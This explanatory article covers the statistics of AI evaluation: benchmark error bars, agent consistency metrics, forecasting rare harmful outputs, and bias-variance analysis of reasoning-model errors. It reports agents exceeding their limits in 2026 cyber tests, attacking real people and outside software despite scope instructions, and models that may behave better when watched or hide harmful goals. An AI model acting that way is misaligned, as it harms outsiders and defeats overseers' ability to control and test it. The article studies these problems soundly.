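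The formula for the standard error also assumes that tasks are independent. This is wrong for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, because a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. SWE-bench Verified takes many tasks from the same software projects, so its standard error is probably also larger than the formula gives.

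Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, because the total variance was already 1/4, and now reruns can't reduce it. In a second example, temperature zero also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. It can lower the score too, as it did sharply for DeepSWE-preview.

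### Comparing two agents

If two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task. Tasks that are hard for one are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Miller's formula for the number of tasks she needs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference she wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' success probabilities. σ²_A and σ²_B are the chance terms for agents A and B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task. If she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

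In an example with δ = 3 points and no chance term, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. He assumes a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, which makes ω² equal to 1/12, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. The correct value gives about 727 questions. His advice is still reasonable, because most real tests also have some chance variation.

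Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times to run the whole benchmark. If σ is the standard deviation of an agent's scores, each agent needs about

2 × [(z₁ + z₂) σ / δ]²

runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. On 500 tasks, 36 runs mean 18,000 attempts per agent.

These numbers apply only to differences on the same 500 tasks. An evaluator may instead want to know which of two agents is better at tasks of this kind in general. If both agents vary as much as Devstral-2 and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 6.8 points with one run per task and 5.4 with ten. Nine runs may therefore be enough for a developer checking a change against a fixed test, but not for a company choosing an agent for new work.

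The confidence intervals and sample sizes above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

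The problem is obvious when an agent succeeds on all 20 of 20 tasks, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%, so the result is compatible with an agent that fails about one task in six. (For a perfect score on n tasks, the interval's lower end is n / (n + 1.96²).)

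### Fifteen models, five runs each

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) repeated runs with better-known commercial models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the others.

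They computed twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** covers how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability** covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both.
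- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task counts as 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Five failures count as perfectly consistent even if the agent fails in a different way each time.

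Of the two imaginary agents that score 50%, the one that always solves the same tasks gets a C of 1. The other, which has an even chance of solving any task on each run, should get 0, but its five runs sometimes agree by chance, so it would average 0.2. The published scores are therefore slightly too high.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to exclude sampling as a cause. They couldn't do this for the reasoning models, whose temperature users can't set, so some of those models' variation may come from sampling.

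Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. Part of the explanation may simply be that an agent that fails almost every task is very consistent. With an average success rate of 20%, C can't fall below 0.36, while at 50% it can fall to 0. So an agent can score as less consistent just because it starts to solve some tasks it used to fail every time. Dividing the chance term by p̄(1 − p̄), as in the calculation for Devstral-2, avoids this problem.

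To test sensitivity to rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. They divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording and capped the result at 1. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the latest models were only modestly better. Most models coped well with simulated tool failures and changes in data format, so it is odd that paraphrasing could still lower their accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even changes in spacing, punctuation or capitalization shifted scores substantially.

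Sensitivity to rewording is a different problem from run-to-run variation. Even if an evaluator fixes the sampling seed and uses batch-invariant kernels, a request to "end my plan" might fail where "cancel my subscription" succeeds. Repeating one prompt would never reveal this. The robustness metric can also miss it, because it compares averages. An agent that fails the same number of tasks after the rewording gets a perfect score, even if they are different tasks.

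Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score. They left safety out because an average could hide rare but severe failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but reliability improved only a little overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no more useful than before for telling successes from failures.

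The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers measure each. Most models scored near the maximum for tool failures and changed formats, so those parts of the reliability score had little room to rise. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so for an agent that solves half of them, the standard error of a single run's accuracy is almost 10 points. The researchers also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and Devstral-2's results show how much the choice of scaffold can matter. The low outcome consistency of the newest models is stronger evidence of a problem than the slope of the combined score.

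Higher accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. At 95% accuracy, C must be at least 0.81, and an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Better models may therefore partly solve the problem, but their remaining failures can still be hard to anticipate. How much that matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It could be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code, but unacceptable as an agent that acts on its own.

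## Forecasting harmful answers too rare to appear in testing

An agent that fails one task in ten will show the problem within a few dozen runs. A harmful answer that comes up once in 100,000 queries will probably not appear in testing at all. If p is its probability per query, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers 1 in 100,000 queries harmfully, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. In a million uses, the expected number of harmful answers is 10, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000.

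In an example with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the expected number of such answers with the chance of at least one. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one in a day is 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any.

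A test that finds nothing still puts a limit on the risk. Suppose n queries produce no harmful answer. The evaluator can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, is the approximate 95% upper bound on an event's probability after n trials in which it never occurs. If a test of 1,000 queries produces no harmful answers, the upper bound is therefore about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 queries with no harmful answers, drawn independently from the same mix of queries that users will send.

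### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to get more information out of a small test. Their method relies on the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given query produces a specified behaviour when the answer is sampled. If a model complies with a harmful request in one of every 1,000 answers, the query's elicitation probability is 0.001. A test with one answer per query would almost always record that query as safe.

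The first step is to estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000. Researchers can sample many answers to each query and count the harmful ones. If the behaviour is a single exact sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, which is much cheaper. They then convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Next, they rank the queries and keep the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000, the tenth-highest score marks the riskiest 1% of queries and the highest marks the riskiest 0.1%. They fit a straight line through these ten points,

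ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative. To forecast the riskiest query among n, they set S to 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and convert this score back into a probability.

As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the query at the 1% mark has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one at the 0.1% mark has 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that every further tenfold increase will do the same. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries therefore has an exponent of 2.67, or a probability of 0.2%. For the riskiest of 100,000, the exponent is 1.78 and the probability 1.7%. A test that sampled one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

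The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws came from. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with scaling laws for training that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, but they do not prove it. They then check whether the forecasts work.

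From the fitted line they forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one answer:

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky.

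### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give a particular harmful answer. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. For aggregate risk, they reused queries to extend the comparison to 500,000. The longest extrapolations covered almost three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

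The baseline method fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve through all scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
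| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The paper also reports that when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In the main comparison, 72% were. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors concern the probability of one exact sentence, which can be so small that a large relative error hardly matters. In absolute terms, the average errors were below 0.02.

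Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer think a model is safe. The line through the top ten scores underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Defining harm as one exact sentence is also narrow, since a model can word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched each one for a keyword. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the riskiest query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

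The researchers also tested whether a developer's standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, could lead a model to make misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere. Where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve forecast. This advantage is modest, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model would do as an agent.

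The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so a different test set of the same size can give a noticeably different result. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the range the researchers checked, although they suggest that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation. A high forecast is still a good reason to delay a release or fix a model, but a low one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

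*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues fixed and instead fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become more accurate. More accurate forecasts would help a developer decide whether to release a model.

### Measuring a small probability with fewer samples

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five openly available models at temperature 1, without trying to bypass the models' refusals. An automated classifier judged which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

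| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even a very accurate classifier can give misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer. But only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests were flagged, so if the classifier's false-positive rate is the same for every model, it can't be much above 2 in 100,000. Most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B is therefore probably real.

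To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample answers from this version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and unsafe versions, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times as likely as in the original. In 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

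In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works well only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original model. If the unsafe version rarely produces one of those kinds, a limited sample can miss that part of the risk. The researchers therefore mix the two versions, or let the unsafe version write the first part of an answer and the original finish it.

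They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one query is little help in predicting the risk for similar ones. They applied extreme value theory to their estimates for many queries to predict the average and worst risk on queries they had not tested.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's activations and token probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers models that evaluators can only query. It points out that a probability has no clear meaning until someone specifies which texts could occur and how often. OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses this by using prompts that resemble real use, but it also becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. *Estimating Rare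 Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probabilities of individual rare events precisely, and presents this as a complement to forecasts of how risk grows with use.

### Two models with the same average risk

Two models can both give harmful answers to 1 in 10,000 queries on average, but for very different reasons. Model A might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any query, while model B almost always gives one to a particular query in 10,000 and never to the others.

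If an evaluator sends 1,000 different queries once each, she has a 9.5% chance of seeing a harmful answer from either model. If she then sends each query 100 times, she can expect about ten harmful answers from model A. With model B, her chance of seeing any is still 9.5%, because only new queries would raise it.

Model A gives the harmful answer by chance, so nobody can predict which user will get it without knowing the sampling seeds. With model B, anyone who found a query that triggers the behaviour could predict the result almost perfectly, but nobody knows which queries do. In the variance formula used for coding agents, nearly all of model A's variance comes from chance within a query, while nearly all of model B's comes from differences between queries.

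The distinction also affects which safeguards would work. At temperature zero, model A would probably stop giving harmful answers, while model B would continue. A filter that recognized the triggering queries would protect users of model B but would be useless for model A, where no query is riskier than another. An attacker would need about 10,000 attempts on average to get a harmful answer from model A, but could share a trigger for model B that works almost every time.

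Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a case like model B at temperature zero, where the only uncertainty is which input will arrive. They note that if the probability of an output is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always produce no examples of it, so the evaluator can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues are most useful between these extremes, when risk varies across queries and rises gradually towards the riskiest ones. With model B, 1,000 test queries would most likely all have an elicitation probability of zero, so there would be no trend to extrapolate. The five models that Angell and colleagues tested seem to fall in between. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, so its risk is not confined to a few triggers. For each of the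 other 26%, the risk could still be up to 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three.

### How often agents exceeded their instructions in 2026

Some harmful behaviour is common enough to measure directly. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during a cybersecurity test the month before. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models, which were told to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

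Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) were affected. If the runs are comparable, the 95% Wilson interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the models differed so much that the overall rate describes none of them well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was affected in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The remaining five models had no affected runs in 44, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7% for that group as a whole.

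The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent could not solve the task within the rules. Both problems make the true uncertainty larger than the interval indicates.

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed some systems as out of scope but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

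Later work showed that the risk depended strongly on the situation an agent had reached. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from one point in the transcript. The model began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. From that point on, Mythos 5 was much closer to model B than to model A. AISI ran a similar experiment, starting the model from a standard summary of its earlier actions. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Sampling may still have helped determine which runs reached such a point.

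In September, AISI published results from a simulation with no connection to live systems, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed local systems. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

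Other tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order. OpenAI says in its Astra documentation that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious flags for Astra, about 6 in 10,000, and 73 for Sol. These results may be compatible with AISI's, because a model can behave better on most tasks and much worse on a particular kind. The average over a broad mix of tasks may therefore not reveal a model's risk in a difficult cybersecurity test.

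Anthropic's search for similar incidents in its own records shows the same problem on a larger scale. After an initial scan for signs of internet access, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. That is a rate of less than one in two million, but all four came from cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. The risk in those evaluations was evidently much higher than the average suggests.

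## Whether reasoning models fail consistently or at random

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how far reasoning models' errors follow each pattern. They did the research in summer 2025 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, to find out whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

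The paper's most robust finding is that as a model reasons or acts for longer, a larger share of its error comes from variation between attempts. The paper originally called this share "incoherence". Critics objected to that term and to the paper's conclusions about the risks of advanced AI.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. Let y be the correct answer and f the model's answer in one run, each written as a list with one number per option. Let f̂ be the average of f over all runs. Then

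average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + average of ‖f − f̂‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The left side is the total error. On the right, the squared bias is the part of the error that the model's average answer shares, and the variance is the part due to answers scattering around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that is variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

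If a question has four options and A is correct, y is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks B has the answer (0, 1, 0, 0), so its squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that guesses evenly among the four options has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so its squared bias is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Each guess is equally far from that average, so the variance is also 0.75. The table shows these two models and three others.

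| What the model does | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among all four options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise always picks the same wrong option | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise guesses among the wrong options | 0.053 | 0.347 | 0.87 |
| Right 99.9% of the time, otherwise always picks the same wrong option | 0.000002 | 0.001998 | 0.999 |

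On a single question, a model's error-incoherence depends mostly on how often it is wrong and only slightly on whether its wrong answers match. If it is wrong in a share q of its runs, it scores 1 − q when all the wrong answers are the same and 1 − 2q/3 when they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Pure guessing is wrong in three quarters of runs and scores 0.5, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in at most a fifth of its runs, and is otherwise right, scores 0.8 or more.

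For results that are simply pass or fail, the measure has a more intuitive meaning. If pᵢ is the probability of success on task i, dividing the total variance by the total error gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

This is the probability that a second run succeeds at a task that the first run failed (pass^k, by contrast, is the probability that every run succeeds). For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, dividing the earlier estimate of the chance term (0.061) by the failure rate (0.365) gives about 17%. By this measure, most of that agent's failures were consistent. Some of them may come from errors in the benchmark, because a faulty test that rejects every correct solution counts as bias in the agent.

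### A harmful act in one run of 1,000

Suppose an agent performs a harmful act in one of every 1,000 runs, always by the same steps, and behaves well in the rest. Its error-incoherence is 0.999, so almost all of its error counts as variance. But in a million runs it would repeat those steps about 1,000 times. A high score therefore doesn't rule out an entirely systematic cause, such as a situation that the agent rarely reaches but in which it nearly always does the same thing.

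The same behaviour can look mostly like chance when measured from the start of a task and mostly systematic when measured from a later point. For Mythos 5, the 9 affected runs out of 43 in AISI's test give a score of 0.79, while the 83% attack rate in Anthropic's replays gives 0.17. These were different experiments, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) makes a similar objection, giving the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model's error-incoherence is close to 1, but RobertM sees no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that such a model would be much less worrying, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between copies of the model and over time.

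That doesn't follow from the numbers. If "bias" here means squared bias, and a run scores 1 when the harmful act occurs and 0 when it doesn't, an agent that commits the same harmful act in one of every 1,000 runs would get almost exactly these numbers.

The two also disagree about a model that hides a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein expects its failures to appear as bias, since it would keep causing the same unwanted outcome. This is true only if the tests include situations where the model would act on that goal. If it behaves well whenever researchers are measuring it, they will see only its ordinary mistakes, which may be random.

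Variation can also be the right behaviour. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random. The security agent, for example, was supposed to inspect four servers equally often and failed because its choices varied too little.

A more direct way to look for systematic failure is to compare wrong answers with each other. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) makes this comparison for six models that had to follow paths in images and give a sequence of eight colours. Each model went through 300 images three times. When a model got the same image wrong in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. Independent random guesses would rarely match because so many sequences are possible.

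The runs also tended to fail on the same images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. The failures were therefore largely systematic. The models included some, such as GPT-5.4, that are newer than those in the study by Hägele and colleagues. But path-following is a narrow task, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning or coding tasks.

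### How the researchers collected the answers

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They collected at least 30 samples per question from four sources:

- GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions with four options each
- MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, from which they used 5,700
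- SWE-bench Verified, the same 500 coding tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used
- safety questions, which ask, for example, whether the model would accept changes to its training goals or try to avoid being shut down

They chose 30 samples per question after taking 100 per question from o3-mini on GPQA and finding that the overall estimates settled after about 30. Estimates for individual questions did not necessarily settle, since more samples can always turn up another rare answer.

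For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers collected the 30 samples by placing ten different sets of example questions before the real one and sampling three answers with each. Part of the variance they measured on these benchmarks therefore comes from sensitivity to the prompt, not run-to-run variation. For the safety questions, they sampled the model 30 times with the same prompt.

On GPQA, the main results for the commercial models use answers in which the model gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter. This allowed a model to express uncertainty without switching between letters. To score these answers, the researchers mainly used a logarithmic penalty, which splits in a similar way:

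average error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and f̄ is the geometric mean of the model's answers, rescaled to sum to 1. Using squared error instead gave qualitatively the same results.

For coding, each automated test in a task was scored separately, as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. The benchmark's faulty tests also affect these results.

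### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The researchers sorted questions by the average number of tokens a model used to reason about them, and coding tasks by the number of actions it took. For every model and every type of test, error-incoherence rose as the reasoning or the sequence of actions got longer. They also asked the models open-ended safety questions, converted the answers into vectors, and measured how far apart the vectors were. With a few exceptions, answers varied more when the reasoning was longer.

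Difficulty could explain this pattern, because models reason longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. A mistake that a model repeats every time is bias, and the researchers were trying to find out whether harder questions bring more repeated mistakes or more scattered ones. One commenter on RobertM's post therefore went too far in calling the result trivially obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. On a single question with four options, the score, which is variance's share of the error, even falls from almost 1 to 0.5 as a model goes from being nearly always right to guessing.

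To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the 30 samples for each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was almost the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

This comparison shows that differences in difficulty between questions can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes scattered errors. Another critic suggested that on many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support more. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers because of how the questions are built, whichever model was answering. It could also be that a model reasons for longer when no option clearly stands out.

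Deliberately changing how long a model reasons is a better test of whether length causes error-incoherence. Commercial models have a reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Raising it improved accuracy on GPQA, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone caused error-incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it.

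But developers don't publish how these settings work, and a larger budget may also give a model more chances to correct itself. Earlier work cited in the paper found that inserting the word "Wait" to prolong reasoning made answers more variable. Hägele and colleagues looked for signs of self-correction by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its own reasoning, but found no consistent relationship between that count and error-incoherence.

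An unusually long attempt is therefore probably a sign of uncertainty rather than its cause. It is still useful to someone monitoring a model, because it suggests another attempt at the same task might end differently.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Larger models generally have less bias and less variance, so whether error-incoherence rises or falls with model size depends on which falls faster. The researchers sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 reasoned about them. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell faster than bias on the easiest questions and more slowly on the hardest. Larger models' errors were therefore more consistent on the easiest questions and less consistent on the hardest.

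These trends are noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. RobertM points out that it fell with size in four of Gemma 3's five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth, and he thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM calls this selective, because in most of the experiments consistency either stayed the same or improved with size. (RobertM's post originally made a stronger claim, corrected after a commenter, David Johnston, objected.) Sohl-Dickstein replied that the conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that incoherence clearly increases with size in two of the three settings in the paper's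 summary of the question. But one of those two is a survey of opinions, and the other uses tiny models trained on a toy problem. The third setting, which uses actual language models, has mixed results.

For the survey, which Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023, four people listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, institutions and AI models. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

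The survey asked how well an entity's behaviour fits a single, consistent set of goals, which is different from how much its errors vary between attempts. People might call a large company incoherent because its departments want different things. The survey is therefore at most weak evidence about the errors of larger models.

### Small models trained to imitate an optimizer

In the toy problem, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest value of a function. The function was

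f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

which describes a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at b. The matrix A determines how sharply the bowl curves in each direction, and it curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The optimizer walked downhill in small steps of fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps and wrote each position and step as a string of digits. They then trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the next step, just as a language model predicts text.

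Afterwards, each model predicted 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with each predicted step determining the next position. Bias was the distance between the average end point and the bottom of the bowl, and variance was the scatter of the end points around their average.

In models of every size, error-incoherence rose as the walks went on. In small models the rise levelled off sooner, once they could no longer follow the right path and stopped making progress. Larger models had lower final errors, but their bias fell much more than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

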